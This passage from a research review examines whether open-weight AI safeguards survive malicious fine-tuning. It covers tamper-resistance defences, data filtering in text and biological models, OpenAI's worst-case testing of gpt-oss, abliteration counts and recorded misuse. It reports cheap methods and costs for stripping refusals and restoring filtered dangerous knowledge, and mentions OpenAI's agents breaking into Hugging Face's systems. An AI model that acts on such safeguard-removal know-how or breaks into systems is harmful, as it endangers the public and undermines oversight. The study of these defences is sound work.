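Six of the defences share a template that makes refusals stable under small disturbances. The developer searches a permitted range for the disturbance δ that does the most damage, and trains the model to behave well even then. This means minimising the largest value of L_align(θ + δ), plus a term that protects general ability. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the model's internal activity while training it to refuse.

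With RepNoise, the developer instead tries to erase harmful information from the model. Training pushes the model's internal activity in response to harmful material towards random noise, so that an attacker has less of that information to use when fine-tuning.

Another six defences, one of which also uses the erasing template, rehearse the attack. The developer simulates a short burst of malicious fine-tuning, which turns the weights θ into altered weights θ′, and then minimises

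L_align(θ) + λR(θ′)

where R is a penalty for an unwanted result after the simulated attack and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The same formula can serve either strategy. In a defence called TAR, the penalty is high if the attacked model has become better at harmful tasks, which is anchoring. In CTRAP, it is high if the attacked model still works on ordinary conversation, which is self-destruction.

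The remaining template, used by SEAM and SDD, ties harmful and ordinary abilities together without simulating an attack. A developer using SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. An attacker has to undo this training, which the developer hopes will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

Each template assumes something about the attacker, such as how far the weights will move or how many steps the attack will last. The developer cannot enforce that assumption after release. Zloczower and colleagues therefore predicted that these defences would weaken if an attacker kept training.

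### What happens when the attacker keeps training

They tested the prediction with six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) on four open-weight models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They fine-tuned each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step. They did 72 of these runs, plus 12 on undefended models for comparison. Each run consisted of three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. Even if the examples averaged 500 tokens, a run would take about 27 minutes on one H100 and cost $1.23 at the rental price used earlier.

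At 21 points in each run, the researchers had the model answer 1,000 harmful requests it had not trained on. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how useful it was for the harmful purpose. The researchers measured general ability with 600 questions.

In all 72 runs, the model scored higher for harmfulness at the end than at release. The rise averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. Most of the defended models became more harmful within the first pass of training, as the undefended ones did. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to the final score, with the six defended models finishing between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528.

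The main exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069. VAA trains a model to keep refusing when its weights are changed, with extra emphasis on the examples it handles worst. But even before any attack, the defended Zephyr averaged only 42.5% on the general questions, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version, and few developers would accept such a loss. On Qwen3, VAA let harmfulness rise as high as 0.363, but general ability fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, which left the attacker with a poor model. CTRAP is designed to leave attackers with a poor model, but on Zephyr general ability fell only from 57.4% to 50.1% while harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

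The researchers kept the attack simple and did not tailor it to any defence, so a skilled attacker might do better. VAA's success on Zephyr might not last through a longer attack. However, the researchers ran each combination only once, used a single set of harmful examples and tested no defence based on erasing information.

Earlier outside tests had also undercut developers' claims. Qi and colleagues re-examined RepNoise and TAR and found that small changes to the test, such as a different random seed, could overturn the original conclusions. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps at most. Defences that last longer tend to make the model worse at other tasks.

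Shared tests would make such claims easier to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) offers one for fine-tuning and other kinds of tampering. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues) measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when its safeguards are removed. In two model families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, this gap widened with model size. An attacker therefore gains more by removing refusals from a large model than from a small one.

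### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

All the defences described so far try to suppress something the model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to stop the model from learning it, by removing documents about dangerous biology from the pre-training data. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the flagged documents, which were 8% to 9% of the total. In a gentler version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

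The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests, but did no better than chance on one type of question about the filtered topics. They resisted fine-tuning on text about those topics for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading alternative that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics.

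*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands more. They suggest that good data may be harder to get than compute. The collection that supplied their fine-tuning text cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and truly dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. This could deter an individual or a small group, but only one person has to succeed, because anyone can then copy the data set or the resulting model.

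Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but none of the defences held once the attacker also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can already find the information may gain little from the model. They also tried teaching a model false information about the dangerous topics, but this worked no better than filtering alone.

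Filtering seems to work better against some dangers than others. It can remove specialised knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, but it has not reliably prevented toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues add that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. They also say it is unclear whether filtering can limit hacking ability, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. If it cannot, the most promising safeguard would do little to prevent cybercrime.

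### A dispute over the cause of the resistance

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) challenged the idea that missing knowledge had made the filtered models resistant. They fine-tuned the models that O'Brien and colleagues had released for 293 steps. The unfiltered model then answered 68.9% of the training questions correctly, and the filtered model 58.5%. With an adjustment that took little compute and left its initial answers unchanged, the filtered model reached 69.3%. A comparable adjustment to the unfiltered model made it learn more slowly than the original filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance.

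Their results support a weaker conclusion, that a change that takes little effort can remove much of the measured advantage of filtering. On questions outside the training set, the adjusted filtered model scored 54.0%, up from 45.3% but still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and scores varied by several points between runs, so the remaining gap could be real or due to chance. The attack was also far shorter than the 10,000 steps in the original study.

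Rosati and colleagues also make a broader theoretical argument that a model's ignorance at release does not determine how quickly it can learn. They construct a toy model whose output contains no information about a task, but which masters the task in a single training step because it already has the features it needs. A real model that knows ordinary biology might likewise need little further training to learn a dangerous branch of it. To guarantee resistance, a developer would have to show that no available attack could teach the model quickly, which is much harder than showing that it fails a test today. Rosati and colleagues accept that filtering can still be useful without such a guarantee. An earlier paper from the same group, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), sets theoretical limits on defences that work by slowing an attacker's training, and suggests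 cryptography and changes to model design as more promising directions.

### Does resistance grow with the size of the model?

The models in these studies are far smaller than leading ones such as Kimi K3. If resistance to fine-tuning grew quickly with model size, safeguards that cost $50 to undo in a small model might be worth having in a large one.

Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering training data creates a safeguard that survives fine-tuning in protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Developers usually release such models openly, and some could help with designing dangerous viruses. The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the larger models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. But fine-tuning on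 the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, at 3 billion weights, took between 1.4 × 10^19 and 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP and cost $47 to $79. At 150 million weights, fine-tuning took less than 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

If the cost kept rising in proportion to the number of weights, undoing the filter on a model with 100 billion weights would cost at most about $2,600. This is a rough extrapolation from protein models to models more than thirty times larger. That amount would be a serious expense for some individuals, but not much of one for a startup or a successful criminal group.

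More precise filtering may help. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine, as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting compute roughly 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. However, these figures measure how little the model knew at release, which may not make it resistant to fine-tuning, for the reasons Rosati and colleagues give.

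In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. While pre-training a model on filtered text, they periodically trained it to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. They then measured how much medical text the model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1 billion weights, it needed 2.09 million tokens, about 21 times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in a model about a ninth of the size, so the method may work even better in larger models. But training a 1-billion-weight model on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute on an H100 and costs roughly two cents.

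A safeguard can raise an attacker's costs only up to the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. Current safeguards are far below that limit. The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' models used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and restoring the largest protein model took at most about 0.4% of its original compute. The limit is also falling as training methods improve. Stronger safeguards might give society some time to prepare, especially with the largest models, but they cannot offer permanent protection.

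A developer who wants stronger protection than that would have to release less than the full weights. Casper and colleagues describe several options, such as keeping part of the model on the developer's server, tying it to particular hardware or releasing it in encrypted form. Each removes some of the freedom that makes open-weight models useful. Current encryption methods also work only on models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny fraction of the size of today's leading models.

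### How current releases behave before anyone modifies them

An attacker may have no safeguard to remove. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused nothing when the nonprofit SaferAI tested it on offensive hacking and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

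The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got a more mixed result when it ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. Publicly known prompts for getting around refusals often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to develop a working attack on software without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models.

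The two sets of results are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's ten, included no stated harmful purpose. A criminal can leave the purpose out, so refusals that depend on it offer little protection. Stricter refusals would also hinder defenders, who do similar work. The Next Web reports that the model-sharing site Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

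Evidence on other open-weight models is thinner. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found that all three did worse on safety tests than Claude Opus 4.8. Ubicloud, which sells cloud services, paid another company, Superagent, to do the study. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of prompts that reliably got past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can still repair those safeguards.

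Z.ai was more cautious with its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Developers still rarely test whether safeguards survive malicious fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported such tests before releasing it.

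## Can fine-tuning add dangerous abilities, or only remove refusals?

Removing a model's refusals exposes the dangerous abilities it already has but doesn't add new ones. If malicious fine-tuning could do nothing more, a developer could find the worst case before release by testing a version that never refuses, and governments could concentrate on the few companies that train the strongest models. If fine-tuning can also add abilities, the developer's tests would cover only what the model could do beforehand, and a small actor could build something dangerous from a model that had passed all of them.

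The experiments partly support both views. Small actors can cheaply add narrow knowledge to a model, especially in biology. Published tests provide much less evidence that they can add general competence, such as the ability to complete long tasks.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion weights, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. Such an attacker is more like a well-funded startup or a rich criminal group than an individual. The researchers also used OpenAI's own training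 methods, which the company considered the best in the field.

The researchers worked on biology and hacking. They left out another risk OpenAI tracks, whether models can speed up AI research, because gpt-oss was far below the level of concern and a little more training was unlikely to close the gap.

The researchers first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, and found that this could be done without lowering its general test scores. They then tried to make it more capable in biology and hacking. For biology, they used specialist questions and practice with a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text.

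OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model would give novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals. They also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from 2025: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table combines their findings with expert scores from OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss.

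| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 42% for the median expert; 54% for a stronger expert baseline | Below both, and below o3 |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile; 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two, about level with o3 |
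| Fixing errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | Set at the 80th percentile of 12 experts | Below the experts and o3, above the other open-weight models |

The largest change was on the test of long written answers, where gpt-oss as released scored about zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser, although the model also became somewhat better at the subject. They built extra training data for its weakest area, finding mistakes in protocols, but it still fell short of the experts. Having the model answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer did not help either. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

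Fine-tuning had less effect on hacking ability. The model's score on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. The researchers also tested models on five simulated networks, four of which they rated easy. Every model, including o3, failed on all five without hints.

The gain was small for two reasons. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Its failures also had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, made mistakes with its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. It had already gone through extensive general training, and more practice on security puzzles did not fix these problems. Other methods added at most four percentage points.

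Repeated attempts could make up for some of the missing skill. Wallace and colleagues estimate that with 367 attempts per puzzle, the model would solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both areas even after this training. The company then released the model.

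### What the test did not cover

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. METR's main remaining complaint was about the meaning of "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it neither published them nor showed them to METR, so outsiders cannot check how close gpt-oss came to them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though it says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

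METR also points out that the study excluded actors with more resources than the assumed attacker. Its example is a biology startup that retrains gpt-oss heavily and publishes the new weights for others to build on. The startup need not intend any harm, but a criminal who downloaded its model would start with abilities that OpenAI had never tested, without paying for the extra training.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open-weight models, so they underestimated how dangerous those models could become. This strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download.

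Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the argument that a release adds little. If every developer releases a model only slightly ahead of the last one, open-weight models can become dangerous without any single release looking like a large step.

It is also unclear whether more biology data would have helped much. OpenAI had cut several biology data sets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. Its closed model o4-mini, trained without that cut, did about equally well on biology tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore suggest that adding more biology text might not help attackers much in the short term. But they also list further pre-training, better tools and larger sets of specialist examples among the steps that might have raised the model's scores.

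### Newer models before any fine-tuning

Open-weight models have improved a lot since gpt-oss. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports how far models got in attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

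Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack at least once. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the testing agencies judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with offensive hacking without objection but failed the hardest levels of ExploitBench, which tests a model's ability to write attacks on software.

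These tests differ from OpenAI's, so the scores are not directly comparable. But in 2025 a fine-tuned gpt-oss failed in networks that its testers considered easy, and a year later an unmodified open-weight model got halfway through a long attack. A year of new releases probably added much more hacking ability than OpenAI's fine-tuning did.

The scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are for the models as released, so they are a minimum for what a small actor could reach. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would show how far fine-tuning can raise them. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, already tests individual hacking skills separately from whole attacks. Running both kinds of test on a maliciously fine-tuned copy would help show whether fine-tuning had taught the model new techniques or made it better at long tasks.

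In biology, removing a model's refusals may already be enough to make it dangerous. SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had been treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology since July 2025. If SaferAI's estimate is right, the best open-weight models have probably passed that level, so an attacker who starts with one has less need to add dangerous abilities.

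### Abilities that people discover after release

A developer can test a model only with the methods that exist at the time. Later methods may bring out more abilities from weights that are already public.

Reasoning models are the usual example. Qwen2.5 32B came out in September 2024 as an ordinary chat model. In early 2025 a research project called s1 fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked solutions, after which it wrote out long chains of reasoning and did much better at mathematics. DeepSeek's distilled version of the same model, described earlier, is a similar case. Anyone who had downloaded Qwen2.5 in 2024 already had the weights needed for this, but a test at the time would not have found the ability.

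Some people conclude that regulators should judge a release by how much compute went into the model and how well it predicts text, because neither changes after release. The abilities that testers can find, however, will keep growing. This is an argument for compute thresholds, at least when they apply to the original developer before release.

The example is weaker evidence of what small actors can do by themselves. The 1,000 solutions came from one of Google's reasoning models, so a leading developer had to create the ability before anyone could copy it. The fine-tuned model had also learned most of its mathematics in pre-training, and fine-tuning changed how it used that knowledge. A thousand examples cannot supply a large body of missing knowledge.

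The gain was probably also unusually large because the method was new. Developers now do this kind of training themselves before release, which leaves others less room to improve the model. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues expected only limited gains from gpt-oss, and they found almost none in hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a partial exception, but its well-funded developer made the improvement.

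Someone who wants a reasoning model in 2026 has little reason to upgrade Qwen2.5, because better ones are free to download. Later discoveries would matter more if developers stopped releasing weights. People would then use new methods to keep improving the last models released, so the abilities available to small actors would continue to grow. It is hard to predict from a single breakthrough how much those models would improve.

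### Specialised biological models

Many models that process DNA or protein sequences are small enough for a small actor to train from scratch, so what fine-tuning can add matters less for these models.

Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest protein model, which had 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, this took 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11), or 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP, which would cost about $11,000 on rented H100s. The developers of ESM-2, the model family whose design the team used, trained for more than three times as many steps. A run of that length would cost about $36,000. Either run would use far fewer than 10^23 operations, the threshold for biology models in the revoked US order.

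Evo 2, a larger biological model trained on DNA, comes in versions with up to 40 billion weights. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether fine-tuning could restore the missing knowledge in the version with 7 billion weights.

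They fine-tuned the model on some human viruses and tested how well it predicted the sequences of others they had held back. When the held-back species had close relatives in the new data, the model needed only 50 steps to predict their sequences as well as it predicted harmless ones from its original training. That took 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $2 at the rental price used earlier. Fine-tuning helped much less with more distant relatives. In one virus family, 1,000 steps improved the model's score by about 20%, and in another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

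Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 could rank mutations by their effect on viral proteins. They compared its rankings with laboratory measurements, using a scale on which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Fine-tuning, which cost about $79, raised the average score from 0.034 to 0.164. That was close to the score of ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered viruses out of its training data, but still a weak match. Some of the information was already present before fine-tuning, since a simple statistical model that used Evo 2's internal activity could predict the effects of mutations about as well as an unfiltered model.

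Maiwald and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model. Besides the recovery described earlier, they found that increasing the model's size was a poor substitute for the missing data. Going from 8 million to 3 billion weights raised the unfiltered model's score for ranking viral mutations by 0.196, but the filtered model's by only 0.071. Fine-tuning the filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins raised its score on viral ones from 0.141 to 0.214. After the same fine-tuning, the unfiltered model still scored 0.091 higher.

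*ViroBench* (2026), a comparison of models that read genetic sequences, found more mixed results. In virus classification tests, models trained on varied viral data consistently beat much larger models trained without it. But the 40-billion-weight Evo 2 matched or beat some models built specifically for viruses, and another model did well without any viral sequences in its training data. On some tasks, BLAST, a long-established program that searches for similar known sequences, beat several of the AI models. A small actor may therefore gain little from using an AI model instead of ordinary software for such tasks.

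In these experiments, fine-tuning added ability, since the filtered models could not do the tasks well beforehand. It mostly brought them up to the level of comparable models trained on unfiltered data. The training data were public, which may not be true for other dangerous subjects. The tests measured predictions about viruses, not the ability to cause harm, and Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects such scores to real biological risk.

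### What a small actor can add

Fine-tuning works best when an ability depends on a limited body of data that the attacker can obtain. For small biological models, the computing costs tens of dollars. A small actor can also improve how a model uses its existing knowledge by training it to use a browser or to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model. Imitation requires that someone else has already built the stronger model.

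General competence is harder to add. To attack a network autonomously, a model must plan, use tools, recover from mistakes and keep going for hours. OpenAI did not produce these abilities in gpt-oss using its own methods and the budget it assumed for an attacker. Better base models had them, but their developers had paid for large amounts of pre-training and reinforcement learning across many subjects. A well-funded startup might get further than that attacker, particularly with one of today's stronger models, but the gpt-oss study provides no estimate of how much further.

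Oversight of large developers therefore covers most of the training that produces general competence, but not the much smaller runs that add specialized abilities a model lacks, or the biological models that a small actor can train from scratch.

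## What have small actors done with modified models so far?

Small actors can cheaply remove a released model's safeguards, but few public cases connect a modified model to serious harm. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds ample evidence of people using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. The data are especially poor for open-weight models, because their developers cannot see how people use them.

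### Criminals

Bengio and colleagues report growing evidence from AI companies' security analyses that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. These analyses mostly reveal misuse of closed services, because a company can study only the requests that reach its own servers.

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its closed model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service, and banned the accounts. If the same person had run an open-weight model on private hardware, the victims would still have received the ransom demands but might never have learned that AI was involved.

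Criminals also sell one another chatbots that they advertise as having no restrictions. According to *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of "uncensored" models in cybercrime, earlier research had shown that criminals increasingly build such services on open models without safeguards. These models are hard to find among the huge number on Hugging Face. The study found them by mapping how models descend from one another through fine-tuning, merging and compression.

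Buyers often can't tell which model a criminal chatbot runs on. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two services that used the name WormGPT. One ran on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral, and the other on xAI's closed model Grok. A criminal chatbot is therefore weak evidence that anyone has modified an open-weight model.

Even a confirmed open-weight case may not be a real attack. Researchers at New York University built a ransomware program as an experiment, using OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b. In August 2025 another security company, ESET, found the program and announced it as the first known ransomware to use an AI model, though it had no known victims. The episode shows that investigators can sometimes identify a local model from the malicious software that calls it.

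An AI company noticed one of these cases in its own traffic, and security researchers found the others by examining software and services. None was found through a rule about training compute.

### Terrorist groups and lone attackers

By July 2026 researchers had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. AI did not necessarily make the deaths possible, since some of the attackers might have succeeded without it.

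In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports on interviews held in 2025 and early 2026 with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich describes uses in both combat and daily operations.

Attackers may not need a modified model for this kind of help. Juelich reports that in 2026 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from four closed services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

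In other cases, nobody outside the investigation can tell what kind of model a suspect used. In August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that the suspect had used AI in the possible planning. Most details were still secret that October, when the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism discussed the case in *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*.

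Claims by extremists are weaker evidence. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a New York skyscraper. The claim suggests extremists know about such models and find them attractive, but the person may have been boasting.

### Counting modified models

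The number of modified models on public websites is the clearest sign of interest among individuals. Many of their publishers use abliteration, which changes a model's weights directly so that it stops refusing requests. NPR found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Free software now automates the process, so a person no longer needs the skills of an AI researcher.

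Other counts are similar or higher. Casper's *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* puts the number of open-weight models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000. A search of Hugging Face for safety-related keywords found about 8,600 entries, and one catalogue lists more than 15,000 abliterated models from over 3,600 publishers. The totals differ partly because the largest also counts compressed copies of the same model, which people make to run on smaller computers. Even 15,000 would be less than 1% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face.

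The labels are often accurate. Researchers gave unsafe requests to 20 of these modified models, which complied with 80% on average, compared with 19% for unmodified ones. The smaller models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. But compliance only measures whether a model answers, and a small model's answer may be useless.

Upload counts are a poor measure of use, because one popular model can have more downloads than dozens of others combined. *what does abliteration actually cost*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examined a modified version of Qwen3.5-27B that had about 216,000 downloads. The most active 5% of publishers account for more than 60% of downloads, so counting publishers equally would also misrepresent use.

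Downloads are a better measure, but still a crude one. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) reports millions of downloads across thousands of altered models. Orr co-founded Alice, a company that sells AI security services and so benefits from concern about these models. One person may download the same model several times, and automated systems download models too. But a single download can supply a service with thousands of users, and people can share copies without using Hugging Face.

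A download also doesn't show why someone wants a model. Security researchers use models that don't refuse requests to study attacks, and police could use them to simulate terrorist plots. Other people want sexual material or object to a company deciding what they may ask. The developer of a popular tool for removing refusals told NPR that a few companies should not decide what is acceptable, and that giving only the powerful access to unrestricted models would entrench their power. According to research by Alice that NPR cites, a user on a cybercrime forum recommended the same tool to someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls.

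Suppose 200,000 people had downloaded a model and one in 10,000 of them intended serious violence. Those 20 people would easily be enough to matter. If the share were one in a million, there would probably be none, but the download count would be the same.

### Startups

Most publicly known uses of modified models by startups are ordinary business. An unusually large example is Composer 2, a programming model that the coding company Cursor made by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 and released in March 2026. Cursor did not mention the base model in its announcement and confirmed it only after a user spotted the name. Lee Robinson of Cursor then said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the compute used to make Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

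By that account, Cursor used about three times as much compute to modify the model as Moonshot had used to train it. That is about nine times the EU's threshold for modifications, which is one third of the original model's training compute. Cursor would therefore probably count as the provider of a new general-purpose model in the EU and have to meet at least the documentation duties.

The EU's safety duties would also apply if Composer 2's total training compute was high enough. Kimi K2.5 uses about 32 billion weights per token, and Moonshot trained it on roughly 30 trillion tokens in all. The usual formula gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13), or about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If this was a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for safety duties and well below California's threshold of 10^26. This estimate is rough because Cursor's figure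 was approximate and companies don't all count compute the same way.

Cursor was not a small actor, since investors already valued it at tens of billions of dollars. At the rental price used earlier, its share of the training would have cost more than $30 million. Composer 2 shows that further training can be large enough to fall under the EU's rules, but also that training on this scale is expensive. A startup that spent a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning would not have to report it to a regulator, even if the fine-tuning greatly improved one of the model's dangerous skills.

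This makes it hard to say how many startups have built powerful systems on open-weight bases. Startups selling a product may advertise what it can do, but they have a commercial reason not to disclose how they made it. Cursor's silence about its base model is a mild example, and there is no sign that it intended or caused any harm.

### What the Belfer Center expects

In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Antonia Juelich and their co-authors. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. Casper, Juelich and their colleagues examined how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack that depends on AI. They described two hypothetical scenarios and made nine predictions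 that future events could prove wrong.

Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the study defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The team took these figures from laws on frontier AI. Casper predicted that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards.

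This prediction is plausible but rules out little. It would be wrong if the attackers used a closed model with good safeguards, but after a successful attack most people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. It also doesn't say how the risk divides between open-weight models and poorly safeguarded closed ones, which matters a great deal for frontier-scale monitoring. Regulators can already identify the large developers of closed frontier models. They may be able to identify the developer of a powerful open-weight model just as easily, but usually not the person who later modifies it.

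The study uses current evidence to argue what could happen and does not document actual attacks. It also overlaps with other evidence on the subject, because Juelich conducted the Boko Haram interviews and Casper has written much of the research on safeguards for open-weight models. Its agreement with that evidence therefore counts for less than agreement between separate groups of researchers would.

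### Is serious misuse rare, or just hard to see?

The thin record may mean that small actors seldom do serious harm with modified models. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They say many predictions rest on worst cases instead of demonstrated use, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) similarly expects the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

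Other facts support this reading. Closed services are easier to use than a private model, and the Government Accountability Office's tests suggest they often provide the same help. The strongest open-weight models also need expensive hardware, so most individuals have to use weaker ones. Even with the right information, an attacker still needs materials, practical skill and a willingness to kill.

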